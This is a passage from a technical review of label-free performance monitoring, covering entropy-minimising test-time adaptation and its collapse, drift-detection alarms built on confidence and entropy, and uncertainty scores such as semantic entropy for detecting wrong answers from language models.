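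On the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Tent cut the error rate from 40.8% to 14.3%. The first step alone lowered it to 17.3%, so most of the gain did not come from minimizing entropy. When Wang and colleagues adapted a network from handwritten digits to house numbers, the error rate rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, studied why the method works at first and then fails. They first removed every image that the network already classified correctly from the data used for adaptation. If Tent worked by reinforcing correct predictions, this should have stopped it from helping, but accuracy on other images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when they removed nothing. They then ran Tent for 50,000 steps on many corrupted versions of ImageNet. The images formed ever tighter clusters in feature space almost throughout. Accuracy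 rose while these clusters stayed close to those of the training images and fell once they drifted away. Tighter clusters make predictions more confident, so confidence can't be used to detect when accuracy starts to fall.

Several studies have measured how minimising entropy affects calibration. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), Tent tripled the calibration error on noisy CIFAR-10 images by making the network more overconfident. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) found that minimising entropy in vision-language models lowers the entropy of correct and incorrect predictions alike. According to *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026), calibration error tended to rise most in the models whose entropy fell most. That paper compares each adapted prediction with the original model's prediction for the same input, which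 gives a warning sign without labels but requires keeping a copy of the original model.

### Collapse to a single class

Entropy is lowest when a model is certain of every prediction, even if it always predicts the same class. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trace this kind of collapse to a skew that exists before adaptation starts. The distribution shift pushes some inputs of one class across the boundary into another, and minimising entropy then pulls the merged group together. Three of their cases follow, two with tissue images from different hospitals and one with ImageNet photographs in heavy artificial fog.

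| Target data and class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4, normal tissue | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5, normal tissue | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Foggy photographs, geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

At hospital 4, adaptation corrected a mild skew. At hospital 5, the adapted model missed every tumour, and its accuracy was 49.6%. On the foggy photographs, accuracy can't have been higher than 0.9% after adaptation. Average confidence would be high in the last two cases, but anyone who knew the rough true class shares could detect the collapse by comparing them with the predicted shares.

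Averages over many datasets can hide such failures. Over all pairs of hospitals, Tent raised the average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on each class) from 87.4% to 87.9%, even though balanced accuracy fell to about 50% for a substantial fraction of the pairs.

*COME* (2024) sorts the many proposed safeguards into leaving out unreliable inputs, keeping the parameters close to their original values, and resetting the model when it starts to collapse. SAR, introduced in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), leaves out inputs with high entropy and looks for parameter settings where small changes have little effect. DeYO also destroys the shapes in an image and checks how much the prediction changes, and ROID averages the adapted model with the original. Nielen and colleagues propose DSBR, which gives less weight to inputs from classes that the model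 predicts often. The table gives their results for a 50-layer network, as accuracy on heavily corrupted ImageNet images and balanced accuracy on the hospital data.

| Method | Hospitals | ImageNet, batches of 64 | ImageNet, one image at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 87.4% | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| Tent | 87.9% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| SAR | 87.4% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| DeYO | 92.7% | 44.1% | 43.9% |
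| ROID | 94.8% | 46.8% | 0.1% |
| DSBR (better of two settings on ImageNet) | 96.5% | 49.7% | 41.6% |

DeYO and DSBR are clearly better than Tent in all three columns, but SAR brings no improvement on the hospital data, and ROID, the second best in two columns, is useless in the third. DSBR depends on a good estimate of how often the model predicts each class, and Nielen and colleagues warn that this estimate may be less accurate when the true classes are unbalanced or the batches are very small. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) found that over long runs, all but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than no adaptation. Resetting the model at regular intervals worked at least as well as the best of them.

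Some safeguards also make dispersity weaker evidence of accuracy. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes SHOT, which lowers the entropy of each prediction while raising the entropy of the average prediction. This amounts to maximising batch mutual information, so a high mutual information score is weaker evidence of accuracy for a model adapted in this way.

Adapting a model can help estimate its original accuracy. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press and colleagues adapt a copy of the model and count how many of its predictions for 1,000 images change, giving more weight to those that were confident at first. Many changes suggest that the images were poorly clustered and the original accuracy was low. They convert the weighted count into an estimated accuracy using a curve fitted on labelled corrupted images. Across 23 ImageNet-style datasets, the average estimation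 error was 5.75 points, compared with 8.17 for COT, 11.81 for ATC and 26.02 for AC.

On images altered to fool classifiers, AC and ATC were both off by 99.9 points, which means the network was almost completely confident and almost always wrong. COT was off by only 0.12 points, as expected if nearly all the images got the same predicted class, and the new method was off by 4.58. But on photographs that belong to none of ImageNet's classes, the new method was off by 18 points. It also can't detect pure concept shift, because adaptation uses no labels and the same predictions would change whether or not the correct labels had.

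### What a second model can add

A second model with different training may be right where the first is wrong, but estimating accuracy from their agreement requires knowing how their errors are related. Suppose a two-class model has unknown accuracy a, and a second model is known to be 90% accurate on the same data. If their errors are independent, they agree on a share 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) of the inputs. Agreement on 74% then implies that a is 80%. But if the first model is 80% accurate and makes every error the second makes, they agree on 90% of the inputs, and the same formula gives an accuracy of 100%. The calculation also requires the second model's accuracy on the target data, which is normally unknown too.

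Li and colleagues do not need this figure. They score the original model's outputs against a reference built with the help of a foundation model. They then set a threshold on labelled source data, as in ATC, and count the target inputs that score below it as errors. They assume covariate shift and an unchanged list of classes.

Their own checks suggest that the foundation model contributes less than one might expect. The table gives the average estimation error over 18 combinations of source and test data, with CLIP, a vision-language model, as the second model.

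| Method | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Treat CLIP's predictions as the true labels | 10.32 |
| ATC with MSP, no second model | 8.45 |
| Li and colleagues' method with random outputs in place of CLIP's | 8.10 |
| Li and colleagues' method with CLIP | 6.53 |

Li and colleagues take the third result as a sign of robustness. It also means that replacing CLIP with random numbers worsens the result by only 1.6 points, so much of the method's accuracy must come from the original model's own outputs and the threshold. The benefit of CLIP varies a lot between datasets. On newly collected CIFAR-10 images, the method's error was 2.14 points, compared with 7.04 for the best method without CLIP. On handwritten digits, its error was 12.42 points, while DoC's was 1.96. The method had the lowest error on only 6 of the 18 combinations. How to choose a suitable second model remains an open question.

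A second model doesn't help with pure concept shift if its training data also predates the change. Neither model's outputs change for the same inputs, so their agreement doesn't change either. The second model can help only if it has information about the new relation between inputs and labels, for example from training on recent fraud cases.

### Knowing which data changed

Other evidence comes from the systems that supply a model's inputs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. The data show a sudden drop in listening. Users may really be listening less, in which case more of them will leave, or a fault in combining two tables may have filled in zeros for people who listen as much as ever.

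They simulated both causes and estimated the model's F1 score in two ways. Reweighting assumes the users have changed but a given level of recorded activity still means what it did before. Optimal transport, used here to match new records to old labelled ones, assumes only the recorded values have changed, not the outcomes. The table gives the average error in points.

| Actual cause | Assume F1 has not changed | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
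|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| Faulty records | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

Each method works when its assumption holds, but does worse than assuming no change when it doesn't. Leest and colleagues therefore use data systems' records of their own operation, such as whether two tables were successfully combined for a given user, instead of confidence scores. They reproduce the known fault on old labelled data, reweight those data using variables that the fault did not affect, and measure the model's performance on the result.

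With missing data in the streaming example, the combined method's error in estimating accuracy was 2.95 points, compared with 4.87 for reweighting alone and 13.45 for assuming no change. The combined method was usually the best on other datasets too. For the F1 score of a loan-default model with missing data, however, its error was 3.39 points, larger than the 2.90 from assuming no change. In these tests, Leest and colleagues introduced the faults themselves and included them in the method's inputs. With four simultaneous faults, the errors grew as the inputs included fewer of them.

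The method also assumes that the reweighted variables capture every relevant change in the users. In a simulated twelve-week deployment, it missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8. The drop occurred even without the artificial faults, and the share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled since the week before. Leest and colleagues could not determine why performance dropped. Labels in this example take 37 days to arrive, so the service would have learned of the drop more than a month later.

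## Raising an alarm from confidence and entropy over time

An operator who can't wait a month for labels can track a score such as average confidence and raise an alarm when it changes. The score doesn't have to equal accuracy to be useful here. If a model is always overconfident by 10 percentage points, its average confidence is a poor estimate of its accuracy but may still fall when accuracy falls.

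### From a daily score to an alarm

A simple monitor works in five steps:

1. Choose a reference window, a period for which labels have confirmed that the model works well, and compute the mean and standard deviation of the score.
2. Compute the mean score of each new batch, for example one day's inputs.
3. Divide the difference between the two means by its standard error to get a test statistic.
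4. Raise an alarm if the statistic exceeds a threshold, which depends on how many false alarms are acceptable.
5. Respond, for example by having experts label some recent inputs, retraining the model or going back to an older one.

Suppose confidence in the reference window has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and 500 inputs arrive each day. The standard error of a daily mean is 0.2/√500 = 0.0089. If the daily mean drops to 0.78, the drop is 0.02/0.0089 = 2.2 standard errors. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.96, so the monitor raises an alarm. This calculation treats the reference mean as exact. If the reference mean also comes from only 500 inputs, the standard error of the difference is 0.0126, and the same drop is 1.6 standard errors, too small for an alarm.

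When nothing has changed, this test still gives a false alarm on 5% of days. The chance of at least one false alarm in 20 days is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. Over a year it gives about 18 false alarms, so if the model deteriorates once a year, nearly all the alarms are false.

A stricter threshold delays real alarms. At the 5% level, a lasting fall of 0.02 triggers an alarm on 61% of days, so the average wait is under two days. At the 0.1% level, false alarms come about once every 1,000 days, but the average wait is nearly seven days. All these figures assume the inputs are independent. If a day's inputs resemble each other, as when one gang makes many fraudulent payments, the daily mean varies more and false alarms become more frequent.

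Many financial firms use a fixed threshold instead. According to Solozobov, their most common metric is the population stability index, typically with a threshold of 0.2. To compute it, one sorts the scores into bins and adds up (q − p) · log(q/p) over them, where p is a bin's share of the reference scores and q its share of the new scores. If confidence followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, its mean would have to fall by about 0.09 to reach this threshold. With 500 inputs a day, false alarms would be rare, but the monitor would miss the fall of 0.02.

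### Sequential tests

A sequential test limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. A simple version allows a false-alarm probability of 0.05/(t(t + 1)) on day t. These probabilities add up to 0.05 over all days, because 1/(t(t + 1)) = 1/t − 1/(t + 1) and every term in the sum except the first cancels.

The threshold rises over time, from 2.2 standard errors on day 1 to about 4.0 on day 30. The test can offset this by averaging over all inputs since monitoring began. By day 30 there are 15,000 inputs, so the standard error is 0.0016 and a fall of 0.0066 in the overall mean is enough to raise an alarm.

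Averaging over the whole past makes the test slow to react to late changes. If confidence falls by 0.02 after 100 normal days, the overall mean falls gradually and takes about 24 more days to cross the threshold.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing), a widely used change detector, avoids this problem. It keeps a window of recent values and checks whether the window can be split into an older and a newer part with clearly different means. If so, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. ADWIN accepts any series of numbers, so it can monitor error rates when labels are available and entropy when they are not.

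### Entropy as the input to a change detector

In *Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty*, Baier, Schlör and colleagues (2021) fed ADWIN the predictive entropy from 50 dropout passes per input. They trained a network on the first 5% of each data stream and used the next 10% to set ADWIN's sensitivity. After each alarm, they obtained labels for the most recent inputs, amounting to 1% of the stream, and retrained the network on these and the original training data.

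Baier and colleagues first tested their method on two simulated streams with known changes. One was a regression task, for which they replaced entropy with the variance of the predictions. The method detected every change in the relation between inputs and labels, after an average of 133 inputs on one stream and 247 on the other, and gave no false alarms. A detector that tested each input feature separately was faster, at 66 and 50 inputs, but gave 17 and 11 false alarms. Baier and colleagues made the changes by altering the distribution of some features, so they did not test changes that leave the inputs the same.

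Nobody knows exactly when the changes occurred in real streams, so Baier and colleagues measured how good the predictions were when the alarms triggered retraining. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing, on four of their eight real classification streams. The results in the three middle columns are based on the same number of retrainings.

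| Stream | No retraining | Random times | Evenly spaced | Entropy alarms | Error-rate alarms (all labels needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 0.139 | 0.372 | 0.362 | 0.436 | 0.471 |
| Insects, sudden changes | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.497 |
| Gas sensors | 0.255 | 0.472 | 0.469 | 0.484 | 0.480 |
| Network attacks | 0.663 | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.964 | 0.984 |

Retraining when an entropy alarm fired beat retraining at random or evenly spaced times on all eight streams, but much of the benefit came from retraining itself, regardless of timing. On the gas-sensor data, retraining at random times raised the coefficient by 0.217, and using the alarms added only another 0.012. The experiment also doesn't show whether the alarms came before or after accuracy fell.

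In *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift*, Winter, Jourdan and colleagues (2023) tested whether better uncertainty scores lead to better alarms. On seven of the streams, they fed ADWIN the entropy from five methods, including a plain network, Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of three networks. All five had average coefficients between 0.417 and 0.426. The ensemble took more than twice as long to run as the plain network and did slightly worse.

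One of the methods, SWAG, averages predictions over many sets of weights drawn from a bell curve fitted during training. It was much better calibrated than the others on nearly all the streams, but its alarms were hardly more useful. This makes sense because the detector compares the score with earlier scores, so a constant calibration error cancels out.

Winter and colleagues also compared retraining at SWAG's alarms with evenly spaced retraining. The alarms did clearly better on three streams and clearly worse on two. Averaged over all seven streams, the coefficient was 0.293 without retraining, 0.411 with evenly spaced retraining and 0.426 with the alarms. On one of the two streams where the alarms did worse, SWAG performed much worse than the other four methods, so the comparison may understate what alarms can achieve. Still, an operator who can get labels and retrain regularly may gain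 little from an entropy alarm.

ADWIN's sensitivity also needs a different setting for each stream. Winter and colleagues used values from 0.1 down to 10⁻²⁰. In theory this setting limits the false alarm rate, but a limit of 10⁻²⁰ has no practical meaning as a probability, so the guarantee is of little use on such streams.

### Testing the whole softmax output

Average confidence can stay the same while the outputs change. If confidence rises by 0.1 on half the inputs and falls by 0.1 on the other half, the mean does not change. A test on the full distribution of softmax outputs can detect this kind of change.

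Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, tested classifier outputs in this way to detect label shift. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, extended the idea to many other shifts. For each class, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the probabilities the model gave that class on source and target inputs. The test statistic is the largest difference, at any point, between the share of source values and the share of target values below that point. Ten classes require ten tests, so each uses a significance level of 0.5% to keep the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

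They simulated ten kinds of shift on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, including adding noise, rotating images and removing images from one class. The table gives the share of shifts detected by tests on three kinds of data.

| Data tested | 10 inputs | 100 inputs | 500 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs | 19% | 47% | 65% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted classes only | 3% | 22% | 40% | 46% | 57% |
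| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 47% | 54% | 72% |

The softmax test was the best overall, but its detection rate depended heavily on the type of shift. With 500 inputs, it detected 87% of strong image distortions, 33% of cases with images missing from one class, and 10% of cases with faint noise. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) later used the test as a baseline and described its results on image classification as state of the art.

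Rabanser and colleagues tested each sample once, and left open how to extend their test to continuous data, where successive inputs are often similar. A monitor that repeats their test every day has the same false-alarm problem as the test on average confidence.

### Harmless alarms and missed failures

A test can detect a real change in the data that does not reduce the model's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and applied it to photographs taken from the other side. Their method detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The method also raised an alarm on the original training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers usually treat as having the same distribution. The sixes leaned slightly further to the right in the training set, but this did not reduce the classifier's accuracy either.

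Larger batches make such alarms more common. With 50,000 inputs a day, the standard error in the earlier example is 0.0009, so a fall of 0.002 in average confidence triggers an alarm. An operator can avoid this by also requiring a minimum change, but the right minimum depends on how much accuracy falls when confidence falls, which is unknown without labels.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling a few inputs after an alarm. They train a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, then check the model on the inputs it most confidently identifies as new. They report that this needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labelling the whole sample. If only part of the batch has changed, though, checking only these inputs may make the fall in accuracy look larger than it is.

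A harmful shift can also fail to raise an alarm. Solozobov simulated changes in a dataset of about 590,000 card transactions, with labels delayed by 30 to 180 days. A combination of label-free indicators detected every change that affected the inputs but missed concept shift that left them unchanged, because such shift can't be detected without labels. A confidence alarm can also miss shifts that do change the inputs. For example, Kivimäki and colleagues tested an online-tutoring model whose confidence stayed high on shifted data although its accuracy had collapsed.

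### Disagreement among plausible models

Some newer monitors try to raise an alarm only when a shift does harm. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose one called D3M. The idea is that if several classifiers fit the source data equally well but disagree on the new data, the model's predictions there are doubtful. D3M works as follows:

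1. Train the network with a last layer that outputs a mean and a variance for each logit. One can then draw many different sets of logits for the same input.
2. Take a batch of unlabelled source inputs and draw many sets of predicted classes for it. Record the highest share of inputs on which any set disagrees with the model's own predictions. Repeat this for many batches to learn the normal range.
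3. Do the same for each new batch, and raise an alarm if the result is above, say, the 90th percentile of the normal range.

D3M needs no labels or training data once the model is in use, but the developer has to build the special last layer into the model from the start.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, given enough inputs, an idealised version of the method rarely raises alarms for harmless shifts and reliably detects harmful ones. The proof covers classification with two classes and assumes that the relation between inputs and labels has not changed. It also defines harm as increased disagreement, which implies lower accuracy only if the increase is large enough. The idealised version searches all classifiers that fit the source data well, but the practical version draws random samples instead, so the guarantee does not fully apply to it.

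The practical version of D3M is also closer to a confidence monitor than its description suggests. It draws each class at random from a softmax output, so the chance of disagreeing with the model's prediction is one minus the probability of the predicted class. The expected disagreement over a batch is one minus the average confidence, calculated at D3M's own temperature. Taking the highest disagreement from many draws adds some random variation, but this also happens for the reference batches. D3M is therefore likely to miss harmful shifts that leave confidence high.

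The table shows how often four monitors detected shifts that lowered accuracy, given 10 or 50 inputs and a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%. Detectron trains new classifiers to disagree with the model on the new batch but agree with it on the training data, so it requires keeping the training data.

| Monitor | Heart disease, 10 / 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 10 / 50 | Camelyon17, 10 / 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
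| Test on softmax outputs | 13% / 46% | 7% / 12% | 16% / 87% |
| Deep ensemble | 13% / 64% | 33% / 68% | 14% / 82% |
| Detectron | 24% / 82% | 37% / 83% | 97% / 96% |
| D3M | 38% / 69% | 40% / 74% | 89% / 99% |

D3M beat the softmax test on all three datasets, most clearly with few inputs, but its results were unstable. On the heart-disease data with 50 inputs, the standard deviation across ten runs was 33 percentage points. A classifier trained to separate old inputs from new ones detected 98% of the shifts there, but only 4% on CIFAR-10.1.

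Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to test a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained it on data from before 2018 and applied it to each half-year after that. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M gave fewer false alarms than the other monitors. In a second test, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added growing numbers of patients from other age groups. Performance clearly fell, and all the monitors detected the shift, so D3M's advantage on these records was fewer false alarms.

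The researchers used past records and created the harmful shift themselves by mixing age groups, so the test doesn't show whether an alarm in a working hospital would come before a fall in accuracy. In finance, Solozobov describes a system by Lebichot and colleagues that uses Mastercard data and label-free indicators to predict a fraud model's deterioration. The system shows that such predictions are feasible, but it works only month by month and doesn't establish how reliable the indicators are.

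### Adding a few labels

A few labels can compensate for weaknesses in the model's own scores. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few labelled inputs with many unlabelled ones. A second model supplies synthetic labels for all the inputs, and the true labels correct its mistakes.

Suppose the synthetic labels imply that the monitored model is wrong on 12% of 1,500 unlabelled inputs. On 100 labelled inputs, its error rate is 14% by the synthetic labels but 20% by the true ones. The synthetic labels understate the error rate by 6 points on these inputs, so the corrected estimate is 12 + 6 = 18%. This estimate is unbiased even if the second model is poor. A good second model makes it less variable, and the method gives the synthetic labels less weight if they are unhelpful.

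The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error rate since the start exceeds an upper bound on the source error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The bounds come from a sequential test, so the chance of ever giving a false alarm stays below a chosen limit. This holds for any kind of shift, including pure concept shift, and for any second model, but it requires the labelled inputs to be a random sample of current ones. A lender can't meet this requirement if labels take eighteen months, but a hospital might if a specialist can label a scan the same day.

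Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per time step, allowing a 25% chance of ever giving a false alarm. They added increasing noise to CIFAR-10 images, and the average error rate crossed the permitted level at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and one that used only the labelled inputs did so at step 800. Schirmer and colleagues' monitor, which used no labels, raised no alarm during the test.

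The unlabelled data therefore saved about 40 labels out of 800. When Zhang and colleagues used the monitored model's own confidence instead of a second model, and squared error as the loss, the alarms came at steps 760 and 790. In a question-answering test with a language model, they introduced harder questions at step 200. The average error rate crossed the permitted level at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. Most of the delay comes from strictly controlling false alarms and from averaging over the whole past, which also slowed the sequential test on average confidence.

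### Following a gradual change

Some harmful shifts leave confidence high but can be detected from the intermediate batches. For example, two clusters of points, one for each class, might slowly change places. By the end, every prediction is wrong, but confidence is back at its original level because the points lie exactly where the training data did. Comparing each batch with the one before it reveals how the points moved, which comparing only the first and last batches would miss.

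In *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025) estimate accuracy from a labelled batch followed by unlabelled batches collected at regular intervals. They match the inputs in each batch to those in the previous one using optimal transport, which minimises the total distance between matched inputs. Following the matches back to the first batch gives each new input an estimated label, or a mixture of labels if the matches conflict. Comparing these labels with the model's predictions gives the estimated accuracy.

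The method assumes that nearby inputs in successive batches have similar labels. If so, the estimate's error is at most the sum of Lᵢ · εᵢ over all steps, where εᵢ is the distance between two successive batches and Lᵢ limits how quickly labels change with distance. If each step adds half a percentage point to this bound, the estimate could be off by up to 10 points after 20 steps.

The table gives the average estimation error, in points, for average confidence (AC), difference of confidences (DoC), average thresholded confidence (ATC) and the new method without extra labels.

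| Gradual shift | AC | DoC | ATC | Koebler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two crescent-shaped classes, rotated by 200° | 35.3 | 37.0 | 36.8 | 10.2 |
| Handwritten digits, rotated by 180° | 49.3 | 51.8 | 48.4 | 9.9 |
| ImageNet photographs, average of seven shifts | 9.5 | 9.5 | 6.6 | 5.4 |

The rotations suit the method because they move inputs of one class to where the other class used to be. On the photographs, the method beat ATC by only about one point, and ATC was clearly better when the photographs were rotated (5.6 against 10.2).

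Koebler and colleagues also trained a model to classify gender in American yearbook portraits from 1930 to 1934, then estimated its accuracy for each year from 1936 to 2013. Its actual accuracy stayed almost constant until 1966, then fell sharply and partly recovered by 1996. Men's hairstyles around 1980 often resembled women's around 1930, which may explain the fall. The new method was the only one whose estimates also fell; AC, DoC and ATC all missed the drop.

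To turn these estimates into an alarm, an operator would still have to choose a minimum accuracy and allow for errors in the estimate. The method already requests true labels for the most uncertain half of the current batch when its estimated labels become too uncertain. On the rotating crescents, this cut the error from 10.2 to 2.3 points with ten requests in 100 steps, while choosing the inputs at random took 23 requests. But if fraudsters change their behaviour without changing the recorded inputs, the method carries the old labels forward and its estimate of accuracy stays the same.

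## Token probabilities and entropy in language models

A classifier outputs one probability for each class on a fixed list. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it uses a softmax to assign a probability to each of tens of thousands or more possible next tokens. A long answer therefore comes with hundreds or thousands of these probability distributions, none of which gives the probability that the answer is right.

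When a model has to answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, its probabilities for A, B, C and D work like a classifier's output. In free text, the probability of an answer is split among its possible wordings, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris". A model can therefore put nearly all its probability on one answer and still give each wording a low probability.

### Scores for a whole answer

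The probability of a complete answer is the product of its token probabilities, each computed from the question and the tokens before it. The logarithm of this product is the sequence log-probability. For an answer s to a question x, it is

log P(s | x) = Σᵢ log P(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, x)

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is their product, 0.36, and its log-probability is −1.02. Each additional token with a probability below 1 lowers the product, so long answers get low scores even if the model is confident at each step. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a probability of 0.006.

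The length-normalised log-probability divides the sum by the number of tokens. It equals the logarithm of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and that mean is 0.71 for the short answer and 0.95 for the long one. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this normalisation has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification. It can also hide an error. If an answer's correctness depends on one token with a probability of 0.3 and the other 99 tokens have 0.99, the geometric mean is still 0.98. The lowest token probability would reveal the weak point, but it is also low when the model splits probability between two synonyms.

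Token entropy is the softmax entropy at one position t, where v runs over the vocabulary:

Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

An answer can be scored by the mean, maximum or sum of its token entropies. The sum, averaged over many sampled answers, approximates the entropy of the model's distribution over complete texts. This entropy is high when the model is unsure of the answer, but also when it is sure of the answer and can phrase it in many ways.

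### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues group answers with the same meaning before computing the entropy, which removes the uncertainty about wording. Suppose a model has only four possible replies to "What is the capital of Australia?"

| Wording | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.4 | Sydney |
| Canberra | 0.3 | Canberra |
| It's Canberra | 0.2 | Canberra |
| Canberra is the capital | 0.1 | Canberra |

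The entropy over the four wordings is 1.28 nats. Grouping them by meaning gives probabilities of 0.6 for Canberra and 0.4 for Sydney, and a semantic entropy of 0.67. If the first wording had been "The city of Canberra", the entropy over wordings would still be 1.28, but the semantic entropy would be zero. The most likely wording can also express the less likely answer, as it does here.

A real model has far too many possible replies to list, so the method works with a sample:

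1. Sample ten answers to the same question at temperature 1.
2. Ask a language model whether each answer implies the other, given the question, and put two answers in the same group if both implications hold.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals to sum to one.
4. Compute the entropy of these totals.

A discrete version of semantic entropy counts the answers with each meaning instead of adding their probabilities. If seven of ten answers mean Canberra and three mean Sydney, the entropy is 0.61 nats. This version needs only the text of the answers, and it performed about as well as the standard version.

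Semantic entropy is designed to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change with the random seed. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may sometimes name the correct protein mutation and sometimes a different one. If the model has learned a common misconception, all its sampled answers repeat the error and the semantic entropy is zero. Ensembles also miss errors that all their members share.

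Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. The probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its answer was true reached 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal features reached 0.687 and did worse on question sets it had not been trained on. Semantic entropy's average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, which ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

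The test conditions somewhat favoured the method. Some of the question sets come with passages that contain the answers, and Farquhar and colleagues left these out to induce confabulations. The method also groups some answers wrongly. When a model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in one answer and to 1 October 1998 in others, the method counted these as two meanings and flagged a correct answer.

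Semantic entropy needs an extra step for longer texts because two samples may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, generated questions that each claim would answer, and computed the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions. This beat two methods that ask the model about its own claims, although one of them gave slightly higher accuracy once more than 20% of the claims were rejected.

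### Later tests of semantic entropy

Later results have varied widely. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) compared semantic entropy with sequence log-probability on trivia, biomedical and medical questions, and semantic entropy did better on all four measures. In *BEACON* (2026), however, semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of only 0.595, while the best run of a detector that combined 31 features reached 0.825.

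In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested newer commercial models, partly on financial documents. The table gives the AUROC for GPT-5.4. The token score combines average token entropy with the variation in confidence across samples. The graded version of semantic entropy uses how similar the answers are to each other instead of sorting them into groups.

| Data | Semantic entropy | Graded version | Token score |
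|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Questions needing several steps | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

Semantic entropy was no better than guessing on four of these datasets, mainly because the sampled answers often fell into a single group, which makes the score zero. This happened for 39% of the hallucinated answers on the ambiguous questions and 99% on the financial summaries.

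The grouping method may be partly responsible. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) were similar enough, instead of checking whether the answers implied each other. Two summaries that differ in one figure can have almost the same embedding. The graded version used the same embeddings and reached 0.750 on the summaries, so the answers differed in ways that the grouping discarded.

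Token probabilities revealed some of the errors that semantic entropy missed. Depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the hallucinated answers in a single group had a lower token score than the typical correct answer. The exact order of the methods is uncertain because no dataset had more than 200 questions and the best method's confidence interval always overlapped at least one competitor's.

Entropy is also hard to estimate from ten samples. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten samples agree and the estimated entropy is zero. A model that chooses evenly among 1,000 answers has an entropy of 6.9 nats, but the entropy of ten samples can't exceed 2.3 nats. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (Ma and Yang, 2025) describes this bias as a long-standing problem when many categories are unseen, and proposes an estimator that accounts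 for them.

### How post-training changes the probabilities

Developers first train a language model to predict a huge body of text. This pretraining minimises cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or a reasoning model, using example answers, human ratings or rewards for correct solutions.

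OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The match was much worse after post-training.

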